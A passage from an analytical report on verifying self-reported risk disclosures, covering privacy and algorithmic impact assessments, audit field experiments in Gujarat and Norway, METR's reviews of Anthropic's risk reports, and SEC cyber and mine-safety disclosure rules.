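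The Center for Democracy & Technology (2008) told Congress that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at agencies such as Homeland Security. The passport assessment was therefore typical of the State Department. Kelly had left Homeland Security by then, and Bamberger and Mulligan describe her successor as less active. If Homeland Security's recent assessments were as long as its older ones, Kelly's staff or procedures may have stayed in place after she left, although length is a poor measure of quality.

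The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar problems elsewhere in reports from 2005 and 2007, which Bamberger and Mulligan cite. The tax service and two other agencies had written assessments of their data-mining projects that did not adequately address the law's requirements, and the FBI had written no assessment for its project. Homeland Security had failed to assess the privacy risks of a data-mining tool called ADVISE. The auditors examined only selected programmes, so their findings do not give a failure rate for the whole government.

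Bamberger and Mulligan compare privacy assessments with the environmental impact statements on which Congress roughly modelled them. Many agencies resisted environmental statements at first. They took them more seriously after a White House council issued detailed rules and courts began to halt projects with inadequate ones. By early 2008, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court.

Research on whether privacy assessments work is limited. Iwaya and colleagues searched four databases and found 45 relevant publications, only 30 of which reported original research. Just four used surveys, and most of the qualitative studies did not properly explain how they had collected or analysed their evidence. Some publications described assessments as widespread, while others found that practitioners seldom knew of or used them.

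Only three of the 45 studies evaluated published assessments. According to Iwaya and colleagues, one of these, by Wadhwa in 2012, found that organisations often completed assessments perfunctorily. Government agencies often failed to publish their assessments or hid them on their websites, and private companies published almost none. Evaluations of published assessments therefore cover a selected group, which is probably better than average.

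In a more hopeful Dutch study from the review, Van Puijenbroek and Hoepman interviewed data protection officers at 14 organisations and found that assessments improved when senior people had to sign them off. Having to sign gives managers a personal reason to read the assessment, though they can still sign without reading it. The finding is based on the officers' own impressions.

### Changing a project and informing outsiders

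An assessment can help by leading an organisation to change a project or by giving outsiders information they could not otherwise get. It can do either without the other. For example, engineers may stop collecting people's birth dates because of a confidential assessment, and a journalist may learn useful facts from a published assessment of a system that nobody changed.

The people Wairimu and colleagues interviewed described mostly internal benefits. Eleven mentioned compliance or governance, and eight said assessments gave the organisation a clearer view of its own activities. An American consultant said assessments helped managers of large organisations find out what was going on. Respondents to the Hiroshima questionnaire reported similar benefits. These accounts are plausible, but people who write assessments for a living have a reason to believe that assessments are useful.

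Publication can make an assessment less candid. Iwaya and colleagues cite one study in which organisations feared that staff would be more guarded about criticising their own work if the public could read it. In another study, a consultant said final reports caused tension because clients wanted to disguise the main problems so that critics could not use them. Another practitioner pointed out that both employees and consultants depend for their living on pleasing the organisation they assess.

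This does not mean that assessments should stay secret. If nobody outside the organisation can read them, the State Department's page and a half may count the same in the compliance statistics as Homeland Security's 40 pages. An organisation could keep a full version for its engineers and regulator and publish a shorter one, but the public would need some assurance that the shorter version did not leave out the worst risks.

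A buyer's assessment also depends on what its suppliers disclose. One of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees said suppliers often made their own assessments vague on purpose. Another raised the same difficulty with the fundamental rights assessments that the EU's AI Act requires from some organisations that use high-risk AI. These organisations have to write the assessment, but they may have little power to fix a risk in a product from a much larger company. Only five of the 26 interviewees said they had done one of these fundamental rights assessments, so there is little experience to draw on yet.

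### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has gone further than most countries in publishing assessments of government AI. Its rules cover any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The responsible department must complete an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final version.

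The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for these measures, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The system is then assigned one of four levels based on the final score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I covers scores of up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV anything higher. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

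The table shows three ways of scoring an invented system.

| | Risk points | Points for measures | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold for measures | 90 | 61 of 77 (79.2%) | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| One more point for measures | 90 | 62 of 77 (80.5%) | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |
| Two risk answers unknown | 82 | 61 of 77 (79.2%) | 82 | 48.5% | II |

A department just below the threshold can move its system down a level with one extra point for measures, so it has a strong incentive to find another "yes", even if the measure does little to reduce the risk.

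The third row follows from the Treasury Board's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For questions about risk, however, a department can get a lower score by not finding out the answer. The example assumes that the department does not know whether its system uses several data sources or connects to other systems. It also assumes that a "yes" to each would add four points, as it did in an earlier version of the form, so the department gets a lower level by leaving both facts unchecked.

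The Treasury Board can request documentary evidence, which should discourage some careless or convenient answers. Requiring departments to choose the highest-scoring option when they don't know the level of a risk would be a simple improvement, because it would give them a reason to find out.

### One completed form

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system for handling changes to unemployment benefits. New information about a claim can trigger a recalculation, and officials receive about 300,000 such cases a year. The system predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. Officials can then close the no-change cases, apart from random spot checks, and concentrate on the rest.

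The department scored 30 points for risk, which put the system at Level I. At that level, the system needed no peer review, no special notice to the public and no direct human involvement in decisions.

Many of its written answers are boilerplate. The department pasted the same paragraph, about how the model "aims to reduce the backlog of recalculation work items", into six answers. Two of those answers were supposed to explain why the system would have little effect on people's rights, and on their equality, dignity and privacy, but reducing a backlog has no obvious bearing on these. A score based on the number of completed fields would still have given the department full marks for all six answers.

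Two of the tick-box answers contradict each other. The department said in the section on risk that the system would connect to other IT systems, but in the section on safeguards it said the information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other. It received a point for the second answer. Software could have flagged this contradiction before publication without any knowledge of the system.

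The department was more candid elsewhere. It admitted that it had consulted nobody outside government, that the system could not give reasons for its decisions and that there was no process for controlling who had access. These admissions did not change the result, because the system was already at the lowest level and more points for safeguards could not have lowered it. The answers about risk mattered more. The department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, but they had just lost their jobs and might disagree.

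In its most useful written answer, the department said the model was 90% accurate at recognising claims whose benefits would stay the same. It added that the worst outcome would be to misclassify someone owed a higher benefit. Both facts would be useful to a claimant's lawyer. But the 90% could mean that the model recognises nine in ten of the unchanged claims, or that nine in ten of the claims it labels unchanged are labelled correctly. Only the second figure would help the lawyer estimate how many people might lose money.

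This form shows that a weak assessment can still inform outsiders, though a single form cannot show how often departments paste answers or contradict themselves. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who uses published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients, according to the version of its report republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Learning that a system exists and what it decides may be more useful to him than the department's opinion of its risks. The World Privacy Forum (2024) also reports that the officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress and have revised its questions and scoring.

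### Inventories of government AI in the United States

The United States started with a simpler request, a 2020 executive order that required federal agencies to publish an inventory of how they used AI. Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked compliance in October and November 2022 for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They examined up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

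Lawrence and colleagues also looked for evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements in three AI laws and orders, and could verify fewer than 40% of them. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to submit a plan for regulating AI had not done so. The researchers used only public documents, so agencies may have privately met some of the requirements that could not be verified. The inventories are an exception, because agencies were required to publish them.

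Lawrence and colleagues blame the agencies' silence on shortages of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and on vague instructions about which agencies and technologies the rules covered. Commercial incentives do not explain the silence, because the agencies had no product to sell. A missing inventory might mean that an agency used no AI, did not think the rule applied or had ignored it. The researchers therefore recommended that future rules state how to interpret a failure to respond. Requiring agencies without AI to say so in a published one-line statement would remove much of the ambiguity.

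Later inventories covered more uses but were still unreliable. According to Sumability's *Federal Agencies Lagging in AI Management and Transparency*, a government watchdog found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had provided comprehensive data, and the other 15 had inventories that were incomplete or inaccurate.

The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of which agencies flagged as higher-risk, according to *USA*, a blog post on government AI (Vota, 2026). The increase may reflect better reporting as well as wider use. An official said in FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories* that agencies better understood what they were buying and were getting better at collecting the data. The White House had also issued much more detailed draft guidance for that year's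 inventories. Without an independent list of federal AI systems, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from each cause.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that agencies had been uneven in appointing chief AI officers, had published few of their compliance plans and had not requested enough money for the work, FedScoop reported. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right about Homeland Security, appointing an officer will improve the answers only when that person also has expert staff and enough standing to publish what the agency would rather leave out.

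## Field experiments and reviews: what outside checking changes

An official inside an organisation can improve its answers but still works for the organisation. Two field experiments, both on environmental rules rather than AI, have tested what happens when an outsider checks. Both assigned the checks at random, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between organisations that chose their own arrangements.

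### What auditors reported when the plant paid them

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, to find out how accurate these reports were and how to improve them.

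Under the existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so an auditor who took every sample would have lost money. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

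The researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at plants audited under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

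The repeat readings also included more very low figures than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a figure has little reason to make it very low, because one just under the limit is enough to avoid attention. The invented figures looked specific but were close to boilerplate, since the same figure would do for almost any plant.

### Four changes tested together

Of the 473 plants in the trial, 233 were chosen by lottery for a new system with four changes. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter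 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. They probably still invented some readings, since they reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with only 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system than at their other plants. The ordinary system's problem therefore went beyond attracting dishonest auditors, and a regulator could not have solved it just by accrediting better ones.

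Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

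The outside checks in the new system made the answers more accurate, but they did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted an audit, which stayed at around 70%.

The trial tested the four changes only together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random. The accuracy pay was also too small to explain the results by itself. The researchers estimated that doing the sampling properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while an auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees in pay for inaccuracy. Auditors presumably also feared losing their certification or future work.

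### The same form with and without an inspector

A Norwegian experiment comes closer to testing a self-answered questionnaire. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes checks that Telle helped Norway's environmental agency design for about 2,000 companies that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. The agency wanted to know whether the companies followed the rules on hazardous substances. It randomly chose some to fill in a form of about eight pages and post it back, and others to be visited by an official, who filled in the same form.

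Between 2008 and 2010, the agency carried out 420 of these self-audits and 114 inspections. It found at least one violation in 30% of the self-audits and 54% of the inspections. Since chance decided which companies an official visited, the two groups should have had about the same number of violators. The self-audits therefore missed roughly 44% of the violators that inspections would have found. (Telle writes that self-audits found violations in "80 percent fewer" companies, but this is a slip. Inspections found them in 80% more.)

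The companies did not necessarily lie about the missing violations. An importer may not know that a toy contains a banned substance, while an inspector knows what to look for. The agency also recorded only whether a company had broken a rule, not how serious the violation was, so the self-audits may have missed mostly minor violations. Still, these companies had a legal duty to answer, and the agency could report serious violations to the police. Developers who answer a voluntary AI questionnaire have less reason to be careful.

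The agency checked many of the same companies again a year later. Among companies that had not been checked the previous year, 41% had a violation. The rate was about 12 percentage points lower among those that had done a self-audit and 28 points lower among those that had been inspected. Filling in a form may have led some companies to learn the rules and follow them, which fits what respondents to the Hiroshima questionnaire said about its internal benefits. But most of the later checks were also self-audits, so some companies may only have learned which answers to give.

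The agency also sent a random group of companies a letter warning that it would carry out more checks. The letter had no detectable effect. Of the companies that received it, 41% had a violation, compared with 33% of those that did not, and the difference could have been due to chance. Telle suggests that companies expected only a warning for a first violation, so they could wait to comply until the agency caught them. If so, a higher chance of detection does little to deter violations when being caught carries no penalty.

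### Why hiring an auditor is not enough

A company can try to make its questionnaire more credible by hiring an auditor to confirm the answers. The trial in Gujarat shows why this may achieve little. When companies choose their own auditors, lenient auditors win business from strict ones. Readers may then see the same false answer in two documents and trust it more as a result.

Who pays for an inspection seems to matter less than who controls the payment. Norwegian companies had to pay the agency's costs of inspecting them, yet the inspectors found far more violations than the companies reported. A company could not pick its inspector or withhold payment after a bad report. AI developers could pay for outside checks through a compulsory fee in the same way, if someone else chose the auditor.

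Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, such as harm to minors or to elections. These are self-assessments, much like the risk reports of AI developers. At least once a year, each company must also choose and pay an independent auditor to check whether it meets its duties under the Act.

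The Act bars auditors that have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months. An auditor also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information from the public version.

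These safeguards resemble those that failed in Gujarat, where the limit on repeat audits was three years, stricter than Europe's ten. But the platforms' auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than a small firm that sells pollution reports for a few hundred dollars. The European Commission can also investigate platforms itself, which could expose a careless auditor as a repeat reading would, although the auditor would not face a fixed 20% chance of such an investigation.

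Platform auditors also have no equivalent of a pollution limit, because there is no agreed measure of how much danger to an election is acceptable. They can check whether a platform consulted experts and tested changes to its algorithms. A favourable audit opinion is therefore better evidence that the platform followed a process than that it judged its risks correctly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

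METR has gone further than most outside reviewers in checking an AI developer's account of its own risks. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose little danger. One section covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This speedup matters because models that improve their successors could advance faster than people can make them safe.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February 2026 report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. A reviewer could find these faults by reading the argument critically, without special access.

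A review in October shows the limits of that approach. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers cannot treat the published reviews as a fair sample, because they may never hear about those it blocked.

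The November reviews were much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

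This access showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

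The factor mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at two. Its published figure, just under that threshold, resembles the pollution readings in Gujarat, except that Anthropic did not invent its estimate and gave the reviewers the document that contained its doubts. The public statement matched the company's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was the most useful part for anyone who wanted to know how close the threshold was.

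In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought the report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic then changed its public position. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that in early November the company's share offering documents said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The review may have hastened the change, but lawyers preparing a share offering had their own reasons to disclose,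 and we have no comparison company to show what would have happened without METR.

### Redacted evidence

The public could see METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to take out confidential material that might help other developers move faster.

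A reader with only the remaining evidence could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was on either side of its threshold. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores it could publish gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

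Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that the case for rapid acceleration is stronger with the redacted evidence than without it. But METR cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

METR did win one important concession, the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Without that right, a heavily cut report might look the same as a complete one. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

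Anthropic has a credible reason for the cuts. Publishing details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors and, if that research is dangerous, make everyone less safe. But the details are also commercially valuable, so an outsider cannot tell how many cuts were made for safety and how many to protect the business. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let public officials judge the evidence without giving it to competitors.

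The table compares METR's arrangement with the others.

| Check | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who received the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant and the regulator |
| Norwegian inspections | The environmental agency | The company, by law | The agency |
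| Digital Services Act audits | The platform | The platform | The platform and the regulators |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR took no fee | METR and Anthropic |

METR avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking a fee, and its criticism suggests that it was not trying to please Anthropic. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to return. An evaluator that depends on access has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor that depends on fees, especially if few other companies will give it access. METR also worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied, and nobody repeated a random fifth of its work.

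### Incidents and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six incidents in September 2026. This counts in its favour, because most companies leave incidents out of their securities filings even when journalists have already reported them. But outsiders cannot tell whether the six were all the qualifying incidents or only the ones OpenAI was willing to discuss, which is the completeness problem Brundage and colleagues describe.

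An outside reviewer could test whether a company's disclosure is complete by using random checks like those in Gujarat. Suppose a company's internal log has 100 entries, and the company has wrongly left five serious ones out of its public account. A reviewer who read 20 entries at random would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the company had left out only one, the chance would be 20%. The method would miss anything that staff never entered in the log, so the reviewer would also need to talk to employees.

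Those conversations can put employees at risk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides publicly gave different accounts, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

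The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to control who shares its secrets, and an employee may honestly believe that an evaluator needs a particular fact. Outsiders cannot decide between the accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may lead other employees to say less to evaluators, who would find it hard to notice what was held back. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may tell the reviewer and whom to ask when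 unsure.

### Claims that nobody can yet verify

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has raised the more basic objection that many safety claims are not yet stated precisely enough for an outside checker to verify. In Gujarat, an auditor compared a reading with a limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, whereas Anthropic's August report defended claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer can say whether the argument for such a claim is convincing, but no measurement would prove the claim false.

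Even a numerical claim can be hard to verify. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's threshold is met only if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. AI, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause. Two careful reviewers could disagree about how to measure overall progress, which earlier period to use and how much of the increase to attribute to AI. The threshold also depends partly on a forecast, because it covers progress the company expects.

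This difficulty is a good reason to make claims more precise, but a weak reason to delay outside checks. METR could not settle whether Anthropic had passed the threshold in July, but its review gave readers a range and revealed a doubt that the public report had left out. Reviewers can also check many claims about conduct now, such as whether a company ran a test on the version it released. A developer that expects an outside review has a reason to word its claims so that the reviewer can confirm them, although it may also be tempted to make them vague.

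Close checking takes a lot of staff time. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, plus the time of the staff it interviewed, and covered a single kind of risk at one company. Every reviewer who sees unreleased results is another person who could leak them. Secrecy also limits who can check the reviewers' work. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full report, although her colleagues had written it. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold.

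Thorough reviews are also slow. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models in early November, just over 16 weeks later, when Anthropic already had newer models. The engineering colleges in Gujarat worked faster because they repeated only a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. AI reviewers could likewise check a few randomly chosen claims soon after each release and save the long investigations for the most serious risks. The developer would have to prepare evidence for every claim, since it would not know which ones the reviewers would pick.

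## Legal changes and enforcement cases: what liability changes

Outside reviewers usually need a company's permission to check its answers, but lawmakers can require the company to answer and penalize it for false answers. When a rule changes on a known date, researchers can compare what companies wrote before and after the change, or compare companies that the rule covers with companies that it doesn't.

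### Warnings about cyberattacks

In guidance published in October 2011, SEC staff advised listed companies to include cybersecurity among their risk factors if cyber incidents were among the most significant reasons an investment was risky. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that companies with such a warning were more likely to report an incident later, but that this link was statistically significant only before the guidance.

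The link between warnings and risk can weaken without anyone lying, because companies may add the warning whatever their level of risk. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 companies have a 10% chance of a breach and the other 800 have a 2% chance. Before the guidance, 150 of the high-risk companies and 100 of the low-risk companies include a warning. Afterwards, 190 of the high-risk companies and 720 of the low-risk companies do.

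| | Companies with a warning | Breached later | Companies without one | Breached later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 250 | 6.8% | 750 | 2.5% |
| After | 910 | 3.7% | 90 | 2.9% |

Before the guidance, companies that warned of breaches had more than twice the expected breach rate of companies that didn't. Afterwards, a warning barely predicted breaches, although far more companies nominally disclosed the risk. The length of real warnings was also related to later incidents, so the text may have remained somewhat informative even when nearly every company included a warning.

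Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*. They compared 279 cases in which a company had suffered a data breach with 279 similar cases without one. Both groups wrote more about cyber risk than before, but the breached companies added significantly more, a difference found only for severe breaches. The difference did not change significantly after 2011. Share prices fell when breached companies shortened their warnings, but did not change significantly when they lengthened them.

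The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues asked whether a warning helps investors tell risky companies from safe ones, while Chen and colleagues asked whether a company revises its warning after something has gone wrong. But Chen and colleagues measured the amount of text, which a company can increase by adding boilerplate. Companies also added more text when their security drew more press attention, so some may have been reacting to journalists rather than to anything they had learned about their own defences.

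A company's warning about a risk can become misleading once the event has happened. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described intrusions linked to SolarWinds, a supplier whose software hackers had tampered with. Unisys paid $4 million after the SEC found that it had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Check Point paid $995,000 for describing the risk in generic terms when it knew of an intrusion. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The Check Point case suggests that a regulator can punish boilerplate, but only if it can prove that the company knew something more specific.

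### Reports of actual incidents

In 2023, the SEC began requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.

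Companies now disclose breaches much sooner after discovering them, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, a dissertation on the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule. Their initial reports of a breach have become shorter and less specific, but they are more likely to discuss whether the incident was material and to file a follow-up. Investors also reacted more strongly to these reports than to other breach announcements, even after adjusting for severity.

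The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures that 48 companies made in roughly the first ten months of the SEC's cyber rule. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) reports that the firm found a 60% increase in disclosed incidents but few details about them. Some of the increase could reflect a rise in attacks. The disclosures lack detail partly because a company may not know what the hackers took by the four-day deadline.

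The two duties have different effects because they give cautious lawyers different incentives. A warning that hackers "may" attack takes almost no effort to add, and no later event can prove it false. Leaving it out could bring a lawsuit after a breach, so the safest policy is to warn of everything. An incident report is a statement that something happened, so a company that has had no breach cannot sensibly file one just in case. A company that hides a breach may be exposed by its customers, its staff or the hackers. Even a report with little detail therefore distinguishes the company that filed it from others.

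The duty to report events also has a weakness: the company decides whether an incident is material. If a company files nothing, readers cannot tell whether it had no breach or had one that it considered immaterial. Some companies err on the side of reporting. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported new incidents since April 2024, 15 under the compulsory item and 26 under a voluntary one meant for other events. The voluntary reports gave investors information the rule did not require, but they also let companies announce a breach without conceding that it was material.

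The rule may not last in its present form. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind it or narrow it significantly, according to the legal site freewritings.law. They argued that requiring a separate cybersecurity section in annual reports gives too much weight to one risk among many.

### Mine-safety records in financial filings

A disclosure rule can change what companies do even if it reveals nothing new. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, so the rule repeated them where investors would look. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) studied the effect of this repetition by comparing mines owned by companies that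 report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not.

The requirement led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary published by Chicago Booth, the business school where several of the researchers worked. Productivity fell by 0.9% relative to the other mines, which suggests that the owners paid for the improvement.

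The citations are better evidence than the injuries. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a company under pressure from investors could record fewer without making the mine safer. Government inspectors issue the citations, so a company cannot reduce them just by changing its paperwork. Another possible explanation is the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people three months before the Act became law. The mine's owner was a listed company, and the disaster may have put other listed owners under more pressure than private ones.

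Investors responded to the filings. Mine owners must promptly file a report when they receive an "imminent danger order", which is issued for especially serious hazards. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when the owner filed a report as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative for citations reported in both places.

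In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a similar duty for AI. A company would have to report promptly if, for example, an AI failure led it to misprice loans or it lost access to a supplier's model that its product depended on. They collected 7,856 AI-related event reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals. In an earlier post, *Quality over Quantity* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), their project said it had not yet fully analysed the text, so it may have missed some discussion of risks.

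Strauss and colleagues think the cyber rule "seems to have worked", which is fair about speed but less so about detail. The mine-safety comparison is also less encouraging for AI than it looks, because inspectors had already recorded the violations, so an owner that left one out of its filing could easily be caught. AI has no such inspectors, and a rule based on materiality would still miss most of the harms to society that companies now leave out of their filings. It would also have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private when the proposal appeared, so Strauss and colleagues want Congress to make it harder for large companies to avoid public reporting.

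### Defence contractors that scored themselves

US defence contractors that handle sensitive information must follow a federal standard with 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, many have had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

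In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP had therefore missed 252 of the 313 points at stake but had reported missing only six. It left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists these dates and scores among the facts that the company admitted.

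The March 2025 settlement was under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who knowingly submit false claims for payment. It also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower who brought this case received $851,000 of the $4.6 million.

MORSE may not have known the correct score in January 2021. But until that month it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems, so it probably did not calculate the 104 carefully. After July 2022, it could no longer claim not to know. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

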